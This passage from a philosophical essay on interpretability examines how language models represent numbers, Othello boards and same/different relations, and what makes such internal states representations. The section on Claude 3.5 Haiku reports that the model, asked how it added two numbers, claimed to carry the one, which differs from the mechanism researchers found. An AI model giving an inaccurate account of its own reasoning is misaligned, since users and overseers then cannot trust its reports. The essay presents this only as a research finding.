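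They found that a model's vectors for numbers lie close to a generalised helix, which combines one straight line with four circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, 7, 17 and 27 share a point. To test whether GPT-J used the helix, they gave it a sum with a different first number and replaced that number's vector with the fitted helix's vector for the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by 7.21 at the best layer. The model's actual vector for the original number raised it by 8.34. Vectors from a fitted polynomial with as many terms as the helix raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect.

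According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14 of GPT-J, bring the helices for *a* and *b* to the last token. Layers 14 to 18 then produce a helix for *a* + *b*, and later layers turn it into scores. Kantamneni and Tegmark take the presence of the *a* + *b* helix in all three models as compelling evidence for the Clock. It is good evidence that the models use circles, but it doesn't rule out the Pizza, which also produces a vector pointing in the direction for *a* + *b*. The helix does worse than a generic fit on some other tasks, such as integer division and multiplication by 1.5, so a model's vectors for numbers probably have further structure.

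Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One gives a rough size for the sum, about 92. The other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to give a last digit of 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer. When the model was asked how it got that answer, its output instead described carrying the one. The two paths may be more similar to the helix than they appear, since a circle with period 10 can supply a last digit and a line can supply a rough size. But the two findings come from different methods and different models.

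The feature that responds to a 6 and a 9 is also active in texts that contain no plus sign, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), citing Feucht and colleagues, reports that Llama-3.1-8B has a similarly general base-10 mechanism, which it uses for ordinary sums, days of the week, hours and questions such as which month comes six months after August.

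### Is a function only a sketch of a mechanism?

We can explain these outputs either by the function a network computes or by the parts that compute it. The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued in 2011 that functional analyses are mechanism sketches, or incomplete descriptions of mechanisms, and that they explain only to the extent that they capture causal structure. David Kaplan proposed a similar condition for models in neuroscience. The variables in a model should correspond to components, activities or organisational features of the real mechanism, and the mathematical relations between the variables to causal relations between the components.

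Egan (2017), in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, argues that Kaplan's condition is too strict. One of her examples is a model of how people keep their eyes still in the dark. The model posits a network in the brainstem that adds up signals about eye movements to keep a record of the eye's position. Only the state of the whole network stands for that position, not any single cell or group of cells. A whole network isn't one of its own components, so the model fails Kaplan's condition, yet it seems to explain how the eye stays where it is. She adds that we often accept explanations that leave out the underlying details, as when we explain a forest fire by saying that someone lit a match, without describing the chemistry.

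The modular addition network is a borderline case for Kaplan's condition. The quantity cos(w_14(a + b)) corresponds to a direction in the activations of many units. A direction is not a part in the way a sodium channel is part of a nerve cell, but Nanda and colleagues could remove it and observe the effect. Although few sciences have a better understood mechanism, whether the network satisfies the condition depends on what counts as a component. It does if a component is anything researchers can intervene on separately, but arguably not if components have to be distinct structures.

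When we say that a device computes a function, we make a claim about how it produces its behaviour. Egan uses this point to answer critics who could also object that a mathematical function merely describes the behaviour we wanted to explain. She contrasts such a device with the planets, which move as Kepler's laws describe but do not compute those laws. In her scheme, a system exercises a capacity by computing a mathematical function in a particular environment. For example, a person can grasp a cup because a mechanism in the brain subtracts one vector from another.

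This answer works for only some of the arithmetic cases. In the *Polymer* example, the capacity is completing a reference, the function is addition, and the relevant fact about the environment is that the journal numbers its volumes by year. The function differs from the capacity, and we learn something new from mentioning it. It also suggests which other references the model should complete correctly. In the small network, the capacity is itself adding modulo 113, so saying that the network has it because it computes addition modulo 113 explains nothing. We learn something only when told that the network adds by multiplying sines and cosines, which fits Cummins's demand for simpler component capacities.

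Functional explanations can therefore be good before anyone knows the mechanism, though they can leave some questions unanswered. For example, "It adds modulo 59" is true of both Clock and Pizza networks, so we can't use it to predict which of them will have trouble with opposite numbers. Piccinini and Craver are right that knowing the mechanism would improve the explanation, but that doesn't show that the explanation worked only because it was a partial description of the parts.

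### A network that adds and multiplies

The accounts so far have used the word "add" freely, but nothing in the mechanism requires it. Take a network that adds modulo 6, and replace each number by the one below it:

| Adding modulo 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The lower row lists the powers of 3 modulo 7, starting with 3⁰ = 1. Under this relabelling, the sum 2 + 3 = 5 becomes 2 × 6 = 5, which is correct modulo 7 because 12 − 7 = 5. Similarly, 4 + 5 = 3 becomes 4 × 5 = 6, which is correct because 20 − 14 = 6. All 36 sums become correct products because we multiply powers of 3 by adding their exponents, and the exponents wrap around at 6, since 3⁶ equals 1 modulo 7. The relabelling changes no weight, activation or causal relation. If the first description is true of the network under one reading of its tokens, the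 second is just as true under the other.

Researchers have found the same equivalence in practice. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, trained a transformer to multiply the numbers from 1 to 112 modulo 113. In earlier work, networks trained on multiplication seemed to use all frequencies, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. Nguyen relabelled each number by the exponent of 3 that produces it modulo 113, and four frequencies stood out. In this order, 496 of the 512 units responded almost entirely to a single frequency, while none did in the ordinary order. The network had the mechanism that Nanda and colleagues found, applied to exponents. Follow-up runs gave the same result for ten primes and about 80% of random starting points. As *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) notes, the non-zero numbers modulo a prime *p* form a cycle of length *p* − 1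 under multiplication, so the same kind of analysis applies to addition and multiplication.

Nguyen says that the network reduces multiplication to addition. One could equally say that it was given an addition table written in code. Someone who saw the training data only as pairs of arbitrary symbols, each with a third symbol attached, could not tell whether the table was for addition or multiplication.

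Even if we call the operation addition, that does not settle which number each token stands for. If we multiply every number modulo 113 by 14, every correct sum remains correct, because 14a + 14b = 14(a + b). There are 112 such relabellings, including the one that changes nothing. Kripke's puzzle about which rule a person follows depends on sums the person has never tried, but here the competing descriptions agree on every possible case.

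The network's causal structure rules out many descriptions. No relabelling turns addition modulo 6 into picking the larger of two numbers, since adding any number other than 0 always changes the other number, and picking the larger often doesn't. A philosopher who thinks content is functional role can therefore reply that the network has a definite content, which is the structure that addition modulo 6 and multiplication modulo 7 share. This reply is consistent, but a philosopher who makes it has to give up the idea that the network's states are about the number 2 rather than the number 3.

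In a language model, numerals have many more connections. The token "6" appears in prices, dates and recipes, and the helix has a straight line as well as circles, so a relabelling that preserved modular sums might disturb much else. Fewer relabellings therefore fit the model's behaviour, but there may still be more than one, because Llama uses the same internal process for questions about months and plain numbers. Whether a particular run concerns August or the number 8 depends on the surrounding words and what people use them for.

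### Content as a gloss

This is roughly what Frances Egan would expect. In Egan's definition, a physical system computes addition if and only if we can map its physical states to numbers so that, whenever the system is in the states mapped to *n* and *m*, it goes into the state mapped to *n* + *m*. The system itself has only physical states and causal relations between them, and the numbers come from the mapping.

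*Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* sets out three claims that make Egan's account deflationary. Calling a state a representation does not presuppose any special relation between the state and what it is about. A state of the same kind could have had a different content, or none. And researchers always attribute content to a state for some practical purpose. On her account, a complete computational theory specifies the function, the algorithm, the structures it operates on, and how a brain or a machine realises them. It also has what she calls an ecological component, which consists of general facts about the system's normal environment that explain why computing the function leads to success there. Everything else researchers say about what the states represent is a gloss.

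Applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku's reference to *Polymer*, the theory would describe the features and their effects, the function that relates them, and how publishers number journal volumes. The gloss would include the claims that the feature represents "a 6 plus a 9" and that its output represents a year.

The relabelling example raises a difficulty for the first item in this list, because it is unclear which function the theory should specify. By Egan's definition, the small network computes both addition modulo 6 and multiplication modulo 7, because both mappings exist. She could accept this without much trouble. In her later account, the assignment of numbers to states, which she calls mathematical content, also has a pragmatic rationale, and she sees little point in asking whether a structure really represents a specific vector. The two functions share a causal organisation, which the computational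 description is meant to capture. But then "the theory specifies a mathematical function" means only that it specifies a pattern under some convenient name.

Egan holds that a purely causal description does not support talk of correctness and mistakes. If someone drops a calculator in water, its physical states follow one another differently from before, but we can call the result a miscalculation only because we have mapped those states to numbers. For the network in the example, however, the same outputs are mistakes under both mappings. If it answered 4 to 2 + 3, that would be the wrong sum, and in the other code it would be the wrong product for 2 × 6. We can therefore know that an output is an error without knowing whether it is an error in addition or in multiplication.

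We still need some standard. Suppose the network answered 4 for 2 + 3 and was right about the other 35 pairs. We could define a function that matches addition except for this pair, and the network would compute it perfectly. We have a reason to reject this description, because training pushed the network to match the table and it failed to do so in one place. That reason involves a causal history and no numbers. It is a further question whether such a history is enough to make the output an *error* rather than just a difference from the table.

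### What it means to explain a correct answer

One could object that the thing we want to explain already involves content. People would only ask why a network gives token 13 a high score after tokens 55 and 71 if they already saw the network as adding. A reader named Wolfgang makes this objection in the comments on Egan's post. He argues that a theorist must already have an idea of what a system is doing to find out which facts about the environment matter. In his view, describing something as a prey-catching mechanism is itself an interpretation, because the same processes could be described in purely chemical terms. He concludes that if practical interests decide what counts as the mechanism, we can no longer separate the theory from the gloss.

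Egan agrees that theorists begin by describing a capacity in terms of content, but she denies that they must therefore explain it in those terms. Her example is a frog that snaps at flies. The same state in the frog correlates with flies, food and small dark moving things, and researchers may choose any of these as the state's content, depending on what they want to explain. The causal process is the same whichever they choose. She allows that explanatory relevance is "in part, a pragmatic notion", and Wolfgang thinks this concession is fatal.

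Egan's inference seems sound. If someone asks why a sacred river floods every spring, an answer about melting snow is complete even though it never mentions holiness. But "correctly" matters more to our question than "sacred" does to the one about the river, because it sorts the outputs into successes and failures, and we want to know why there are so many successes. Egan herself thinks that one function of content is to divide the runs of a causal process into accurate ones and mistakes.

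In the *Polymer* case, the description in terms of content may not have come first. Researchers who already had a feature from the sum 36 + 59 looked at other texts in which it was active, and some of these looked nothing like arithmetic. They found only on closer inspection that there was often a reason to continue with a number ending in 5. The mechanism grouped the texts before anyone had recognised additions in them. Wolfgang could rightly reply that the researchers made sense of the group only by finding sums in it. But this concerns how they came to understand the feature, and Egan can count it as part of the gloss.

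For the small network, we can answer the question without assigning content to any internal state. The highest score always goes to the *c* for which *a* + *b* − *c* is a multiple of 113, because the cosines are all 1 for that *c* and at least one is smaller for any other. This follows from trigonometry and holds for every pair, including the 70% that were not in the training data. The proof uses numbers, but so do explanations of why planets have elliptical orbits, and we do not conclude from those that planets represent numbers. People's use of the numerals explains why we read the output as the right sum.

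Splitting a question into a causal part and a separate standard seemed unsatisfactory for the ten thousand cities, because it didn't explain why the model agreed with the atlas. For modular addition, a proof explains why the model agrees with arithmetic, but no proof leads from how a network works to the fact that Dallas is in Texas.

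## Tracking an Othello board

Researchers have used the game of Othello to test whether a model that receives only moves comes to depend on something like a board. A position on the board is different from the list of moves that led to it, but anyone who knows the rules can work out the position from the list.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore directly shows which squares are occupied, but not the current colour of each disc.

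### A model that receives only moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games in which a program chose legal moves at random. Each of the model's 60 tokens stood for one square, excluding the four central squares that are filled at the start. The model received neither the rules nor any information about which squares are adjacent. After training, its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. A version trained on a much smaller collection of games between expert players made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time.

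To check whether the model had memorised its games, Li and colleagues removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games. A model trained on the rest predicted illegal moves in 0.02% of cases on the ordinary test games. Some positions from the missing games can also arise from other openings, but the lists of moves leading to them were new, so memorising lists could not have produced this result.

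They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, was wrong more than 20% of the time in every layer. A probe with an extra layer of its own was wrong 1.7% of the time at best. On an untrained network, the same kind of probe was wrong about 25% of the time.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that earlier linear probes had failed because of how the discs were labelled. When they labelled each disc as belonging to the current player or to the opponent, a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same accuracy, and reports that a linear probe succeeded even on a single-layer model. The two sets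 of labels contain the same information for anyone who knows whose turn it is, and differ only in how easily a weighted sum of the model's activations can recover them.

The model has to work out each board position from the whole list of moves in eight layers. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer cannot update the position after every move, as "tracking" suggests, because it would need a layer for each of up to 60 moves. Heads in the first layer pass on information about which squares have been played, and after this step a probe can tell empty squares from full ones with 98.9% accuracy. Some heads attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others only to the opponent's. It is less clear how the model then determines who owns each square.

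### Changing one square

To test whether the model uses the information the probes recovered, both groups edited the activations for one square and looked at the moves the model predicted next.

The beginning of a game shows what such an edit should do. D4 and E5 start black, and D5 and E4 start white (letters are rows and digits are columns). In this example, Black opens at C5, which traps D5 and turns it black. The table shows the resulting position, White's legal replies, and the replies that would be legal if D5 had stayed white.

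| | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B** | | | legal if D5 is white | |
| **C** | | legal either way | black | legal if D5 is black |
| **D** | legal if D5 is white | black | black | |
| **E** | | white | black | legal either way |
| **F** | | | legal if D5 is white | |

Changing D5 removes one legal reply and adds three. If the model's predictions depend on D5 in the way the rules require, editing the activations for D5 should change all four predictions and leave the predictions for C4 and E6 unchanged.

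Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe gave a different reading for one square. They repeated this in several successive layers, since later layers otherwise partly restored the original reading. They then took as many of the model's top predictions as there were legal moves on the edited board, and counted as errors the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Over 1,000 cases, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. In another 1,000 cases, the edits produced positions that no legal game can reach. The white D5 in the example would be one of these, because after one move Black always has four discs and White has one. The average for these cases was 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without it.

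Nanda and colleagues got similar results by just adding a vector in each layer, which gave an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. When they changed an occupied square to empty, the average fell to 0.02.

The unreachable positions are the most informative. No list of moves leads to them, so we cannot explain the model's predictions there by saying the edit made the activations resemble those from another game. The later layers seem to combine the readings for single squares according to a general pattern, even in combinations that were never needed in training.

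### When a state represents a square

Researchers in machine learning often call any internal activation a representation. The philosopher William Ramsey complained in 2017 that this habit was turning the representational theory of mind into a "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind". If "representation" just means an internal activation, "the model represents the board" means only that some activations lie between the moves and the prediction, which would also be true of an untrained network.

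Two philosophers have proposed stricter conditions. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input:

1. Information: the activations carry information about the property.
2. Use: the system uses this information to perform its task.
3. Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

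Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if it doesn't depend on small details of the circumstances. Yetman offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a definition.

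The edited square D5 can serve as a test case. It is never empty, so it has two possible owners. If both are equally likely, we start with one bit of uncertainty. A probe with 99.6% accuracy on this square would leave less than 0.04 bits, so for the owner *z* of D5 and the activations *R*,

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R) > 0.96 bits,

where H measures uncertainty and I is the information that Harding and Yetman require. A linear probe is simpler than the layers that follow, so those layers could extract the information too. The model predicts legal moves in games it has never seen, which is robust behaviour by any ordinary standard, and the edits show that the activations have a causal role in it. Yetman concludes that the model meets all four conditions, and this seems right.

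Harding's third criterion, that a representation is incorrect if it leads the rest of the system to treat the input as having a property it lacks, is harder to apply. An edit to D5 should produce such an error by leading the model to predict B5, which is illegal in the actual game. But Li and colleagues would count B5 as correct, because it is legal on the edited board. The model's calculation is the same however we score it, so we can call the result a misrepresentation only if we choose the actual game as the standard.

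Yetman leaves this criterion out because an accurate representation can also lead to failure. A driver who reads an accurate map of Toronto with the compass reversed will reliably get lost. This is a good reason not to assume the state for D5 is wrong whenever the model predicts an illegal move, since a later layer may have used it incorrectly. It is a weaker reason to drop the criterion altogether. Many people would hesitate to say that tree rings represent anything, because the rings cannot be wrong.

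These conditions seem to answer Ramsey only in part. They exclude untrained networks and any activation that correlates with the board but has no effect on the moves. However, we can state all of Yetman's conditions in terms of correlations, effects and behaviour over many inputs. Only misrepresentation requires a standard, and Harding takes hers from the task, which she defines as a set of inputs with a measure of how good each output is. Someone who wants to avoid semantic words can therefore agree that the model meets Yetman's conditions and treat "represents" as shorthand for them.

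### The same account without a board

"The model tracks the board" is short for the following description. Let φ(x) be the position that results from the list of moves *x*. The model computes 64 variables s₁, …, s₆₄, each with three possible values, and for almost every list *x* their values match φ(x). It then gives its highest scores to the moves in L(s₁, …, s₆₄), where L is a fixed rule. This description is a simple causal model that predicts the effects of edits to a more detailed one. The theory of causal abstraction defines this relation precisely.

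A position in this account is a fact about a list of tokens. A program generated the 20 million games without a physical board. The variable for D5 matches the position in the sense that it depends on the moves in a certain way, just as the key at "dop" in an induction head depends on the preceding token. The dependence on the moves is harder to describe, but it still involves only the text.

Anyone who knows L can predict the effect of changing any square in any position without running the model, which is far more than knowing that some activations mediate between moves. The rules of Othello are the shortest known way to state L, so in practice people will talk about discs and boards. But we could relabel the squares, as we relabelled the numbers in modular addition, and state the same rules for 64 lamps that are red, green or off. The predictions would be the same.

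### Local rules

A rival account replaces the board with many small rules, each of which raises or lowers the scores of one or more squares based on a few moves. One rule might raise the scores of C4, C6 and E6 when C5 is the only move so far. Another might raise the score of an empty square late in the game if the opponent's discs surround it.

Nanda and colleagues found signs of such rules. If the model always computed the board first, all 64 readings should be correct in an earlier layer than the predicted moves. From about the thirtieth move on, the moves were often correct in an earlier layer than the readings, and this became more common as the game went on. The pattern held when they required only 90% of the squares to be correct, or only the squares needed to make the legal moves legal. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough at this stage, because few squares are empty and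 most of those are legal moves.

We have just described this change during the game as a difference between the layer in which the scores settle and the layer in which the probe's readings match φ(x). Yetman's claim that no one could have explained it without a representation-based approach therefore seems too strong. The concept of a board helped researchers decide what to measure, but their result does not depend on the readings being about a board.

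Editing the board also worked late in the game, with an average of 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without an edit. The model therefore seems to have several ways to find a legal move, and to use the board variables even when it probably doesn't need them.

Local rules and board variables can also belong to the same mechanism. The model has to compute who owns D5 somehow, and since it can't replay the game in eight layers, it may do so with many partial rules. The two accounts differ on whether the rules for the next move depend directly on the list of moves or on a shared set of variables. If the rules for B5, C6, D3 and F5 each used the list of moves separately, one edit to D5 would be unlikely to change all four outputs correctly. The low error rates across 2,000 edits are strong evidence for shared variables, but they don't rule out additional rules that bypass those variables.

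### Grouping positions by their legal moves

Different positions can have the same legal moves. Since training rewarded the model only for predicting the next move, distinguishing such positions may have done little to improve its performance. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by examining what a trained model learns when it is trained further.

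They assigned 0 or 1 at random to each position, trained the model further on a small sample of move lists with these labels, and recorded its answers for other lists. They repeated this with many random assignments. If m(x) is the retrained model's answer for the list *x*, they measured two probabilities:

respecting positions: P(m(x) = m(x′)), given that φ(x) = φ(x′)

distinguishing positions: P(m(x) ≠ m(x′)), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′).

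Both are necessary, because a model that always answers 0 would respect every position without distinguishing any. Neither depends on whether we describe discs by colour or by owner, since all that matters is whether positions are the same.

The models trained on Othello games tended only weakly to generalise by board position, and more by the set of legal next moves. Vafa and colleagues found a similar result in physics. They took a transformer that accurately predicted the orbits of planets and trained it to predict the forces on them. The predicted forces did not follow Newton's law, and the law they implied changed from one set of data to another.

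This result is consistent with the editing experiments. Editing shows what a trained model's existing weights do, while further training changes the weights and shows what the model can easily learn. The scores come from the last layers, so those layers have to make the legal moves easy to read off. When the model is trained on a new task with few examples, it may therefore learn to rely on the legal moves. This is a guess, but it would explain both findings.

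The grouping by legal moves also can't fully explain the activations. A linear probe recovers nearly every square, including squares whose owner makes no difference to the next move. The editing experiments could not have shown whether the model uses the information about those squares, because they measured only errors in the next move. A better test would be to edit a square that matters only several moves later, let the game continue, and see whether the edit changes the later predictions.

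Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, reach a more favourable conclusion about the board. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello games. When trained on all the synthetic games, each model predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. Error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% when the models had to produce two moves in a row. This increase is hard to interpret, because a model that receives its own legal first move as input should be no more likely to err on the second than on any other move.

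Yuan and Søgaard's main evidence comes from looking for a linear map from one model's final-layer vectors to another's. When the method was given no matched pairs of vectors, the average similarity after mapping ranged from 72.6% to 97.2% across pairs of models. I disagree with Yuan and Søgaard that their results are considerably stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier work. The final layer produces the scores, so two models that predict similar moves should have similar vectors there whether or not either has a board. The models in this comparison were also trained on only 20,000 games, and on the synthetic games such models predicted illegal moves at least a quarter of the time.

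### Content from matching structure

Another argument that the model represents a board starts from the resemblance between them. On structural accounts of representation, internal states can represent things because the relations among the states mirror the relations among the things. The usual example is the place cells in a rat's brain. Each is most active in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to have strong connections. According to some models of navigation, rats use this pattern to plan routes.

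A structural match is not enough to ground content, because such matches are easy to find. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, imagines that distances between states of a frog's brain happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, though the frog's brain does not represent the asteroids. Williams sets two conditions for a match to ground content. Later processing must be sensitive to the relations among the internal states, and the system's success must depend on how well those relations match the ones outside.

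Some of the evidence for an Othello board has so far failed to meet the first condition. When Li and colleagues plotted the weights of their probes in three dimensions and joined the points for neighbouring squares, the result looked somewhat like a board. The plot for an untrained network also did, though it was more jumbled. Yuan and Søgaard found that the vectors for neighbouring squares tended to be close to each other. Neither observation shows that anything in the model responds to how close the vectors are to each other. Williams compares such cases to neurons that happen to differ slightly in colour, in a way that might match the order of something in the world, even though nothing in the brain responds to their colours.

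The 64 variables do better. Changing D5 to white makes B5 a legal reply only if C5 is black, so the correct response to an edit depends on how several squares are related. The model responds correctly to edits in many different positions, which shows that its later layers are sensitive to such relations. Its success also depends on the variables matching the actual position. If we make the variable for D5 disagree with that position, the model predicts moves that are illegal in the actual game.

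It is harder to show that the variables have to match the board rather than some other structure. Williams warns that a match with one structure may be a side effect of a match with another. For example, a model might arrange colour words like the colours themselves only because people use words for similar colours in similar ways. He proposes adjusting the activations to fit each structure more closely in turn and seeing which change improves performance more, by a standard that depends on the model's training. He notes that this works only if the two structures differ. In Othello, the rules of the board generated all the statistics of the random games, so the structure of the board and the structure of the statistics hardly differ. They do differ in unreachable positions, for which there are no statistics, and there the model's predictions follow the rules. But those predictions are successes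 only when judged against the edited board, and training never used that standard.

Even if the match explains the model's success, a structural account cannot establish that the 64 variables are about squares rather than lamps unless it adds a fact about where the games came from.

### Positions the model never met

The descriptions differ most clearly in what they predict for cases outside the training data:

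| Description | Games with a missing opening | An edited, unreachable position | A new task that depends on the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised games | Many illegal moves | No definite prediction | No general pattern |
| Board variables | Legal moves | Moves legal on the edited board | Depends on whether the new task uses the variables |
| Local rules that read moves directly | Legal moves where the rules still apply | Little or patchy change | No general pattern |
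| Groups with the same legal moves | Legal moves if new lists fall into the right groups | No prediction of which moves change | The same answer for positions with the same legal moves |
| Finding | 0.02% illegal (Li and colleagues) | 0.06 errors, against 2.59 without an edit (Li and colleagues) | Answers tend to follow the legal moves (Vafa and colleagues) |

The claim "It represents the board" does not have its own row. If it is shorthand for the account in terms of board variables, it leads to the same predictions. But people usually take it to imply more. Someone who has a chessboard in mind can answer new questions about it, such as how many pieces stand on the edge, without relearning the position for each one. If we expect the same of the Othello model, we will get the last column wrong. The causal account gives us no reason to expect this, because it covers only how the variables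 affect the next move.

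## Judging whether two pairs match

Researchers found the Othello model's board variables by choosing which patterns in its activations to look for. A simpler task, judging whether two pairs of objects match, shows how much can depend on that choice. The answer should be "match" if the objects within each pair are identical, or if they differ within each pair, and "no match" otherwise. For example, a pair of diamonds matches a pair of smiling faces, and a diamond with a square matches a smiling face with a frowning one.

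Psychologists use the task to test for abstract thought, because the answer depends on a relation between relations. Humans and chimpanzees can do it, while pigeons and other primates have not shown that they can. Children can do it from about age two with some help from symbols. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use the task to ask what it takes for a system to carry out a particular algorithm rather than just give the same answers as that algorithm.

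### A circuit with three comparisons

The obvious algorithm compares the objects in the first pair, then those in the second, and then the two results. We can write it as a causal model, which consists of variables, the values each variable can take, and a rule that sets each variable from the others. If the objects are coded as 0 or 1, the inputs are A₁ to A₄ and the rules are

B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, and 0 otherwise

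B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, and 0 otherwise

C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, and 0 otherwise.

C is the answer, where 1 means "match". An intervention replaces a rule with a constant. For example, if we fix B₂ at 1, C no longer depends on the second pair. An interchange intervention takes the constant from another run. We run the model on one input, called the source, and note the value of a variable. Then we run it on a second input, called the base, with the variable fixed at that value.

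To compare a network with this circuit, we need a translation τ from states of the network to states of the circuit, and a translation ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the circuit. If L is the network and H the circuit, the circuit is an abstraction of the network when

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)) for every intervention i in a chosen set.

On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then run the circuit. Both routes must end in the same state. Since giving the network an input also counts as an intervention, the condition also covers the network's ordinary behaviour. We can state the condition in terms of values and rules without saying what any of them are about.

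### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger and colleagues describe a network that satisfies this condition. It has four inputs, two layers of four units and one output. Every unit replaces a negative sum with 0, which we can write as [z]₊. The first layer computes

h₁ = [x₁ − x₂]₊, h₂ = [x₂ − x₁]₊, h₃ = [x₃ − x₄]₊, h₄ = [x₄ − x₃]₊.

Let p = h₁ + h₂ and q = h₃ + h₄. These are the sizes of the differences within the two pairs. The second layer computes [p − q]₊, [q − p]₊, p and q, and the output is

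y = [ |p − q| − 0.99(p + q) ]₊.

In the translation, B₁ is 1 if h₁ and h₂ are equal, B₂ is 1 if h₃ and h₄ are equal, and C is 1 if y is 0. The second layer has no counterpart in the circuit. Three inputs show how it works:

| Input | First layer | Second layer | Output y | B₁, B₂, C in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1, 1 (match) |
| 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | 0, 1, 0 (no match) |
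| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, because the sum is −1.98 | 0, 0, 1 (match) |

A version of the paper prints the last two output weights as +0.99, which must be a slip. With plus signs, the third input would give 1.98 and the network would wrongly answer "no match". *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for a larger network of the same kind, with minus signs in these places. The weights must also be slightly smaller than 1 in size, since with −1 the second input would give 0 as well.

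The base 1, 1, 0, 0 and the source 1, 0, 0, 1 both give "match" without intervention. If we copy h₃ and h₄ from the source, the first layer of the base run becomes 0, 0, 0, 1. Then p is 0, q is 1 and y is 0.01, so the network outputs "no match". In the circuit, the same intervention changes B₂ to 0 and leaves B₁ at 1, which also gives "no match".

When each input is 0 or 1, p and q can each only be 0 or 1, and everything after the first layer depends only on p and q. The three rows and the intervention cover all four combinations, so the network agrees with the circuit under every interchange intervention on these units.

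The network and the circuit can disagree when we set units to values that no input produces. Suppose we set h₁ and h₂ to 1 and leave h₃ and h₄ at 0. The units in each group are equal, so the translation gives B₁ = B₂ = 1 and the circuit outputs "match". But p is now 2 and y is 0.02, so the network outputs "no match". Geiger and colleagues therefore limit interventions to values that some input can produce.

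### Changing the coordinates

Training seldom produces such a tidy network. It tends to spread each variable over many units, and each unit contributes to several variables. Suppose two units hold u = (a − b)/√2 and v = (a + b)/√2. Neither unit corresponds to *a* or *b*, but rotating the plane by 45 degrees recovers both, since a = (u + v)/√2 and b = (v − u)/√2. Changing *a* without changing *b* requires changing both units.

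Geiger and colleagues therefore allow a change of coordinates before the grouping. They define a network as implementing an algorithm if we can map its activations one-to-one onto new variables and then group those variables so that the algorithm is an abstraction of the result. The definition depends on which changes of coordinates are allowed, such as all rotations or all one-to-one functions.

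Distributed alignment search looks for a suitable mapping between the network and the algorithm without changing the network's weights. For each interchange intervention, the algorithm gives a target answer, and the method gradually adjusts the mapping until the network usually produces that answer. Researchers then test the mapping on examples that weren't used to fit it. They measure interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of interventions for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

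Some researchers had argued that neural networks could not generalise properly on tasks like this one. In earlier work that Geiger and colleagues summarise, trained networks did generalise, and the circuit with three comparisons was an abstraction of such a network. A rotation of the network's activations was enough to show this, though no grouping of its units was.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with networks that had three layers of 16 units. Each object was a list of four numbers, and the networks answered more than 99% of questions correctly. Rotations worked well in the early layers, but their accuracy fell substantially in the third. When a more flexible kind of mapping replaced the rotations, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. The results with rotations therefore don't establish that the network keeps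 the two comparisons apart at first and then merges them into an answer.

### Any network, any algorithm

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle had argued that on a simple view of computation, almost any physical system performs almost any computation, because we can always match up its states with those of the computation. David Chalmers and others replied that the system's parts must also have the right causal relations to each other. Sutter and colleagues proved that a similar problem returns even with causal requirements, if we put no limit on the mappings. Their theorem has five assumptions:

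1. The inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has a large enough supply of activations that lead to it.
4. The network is big enough for the algorithm, with a separate unit for each variable, in the right order, and at least one spare unit in each layer.
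5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm that gives the same answers as the network on the task is an abstraction of the network after some change of coordinates, no matter how the algorithm reaches those answers.

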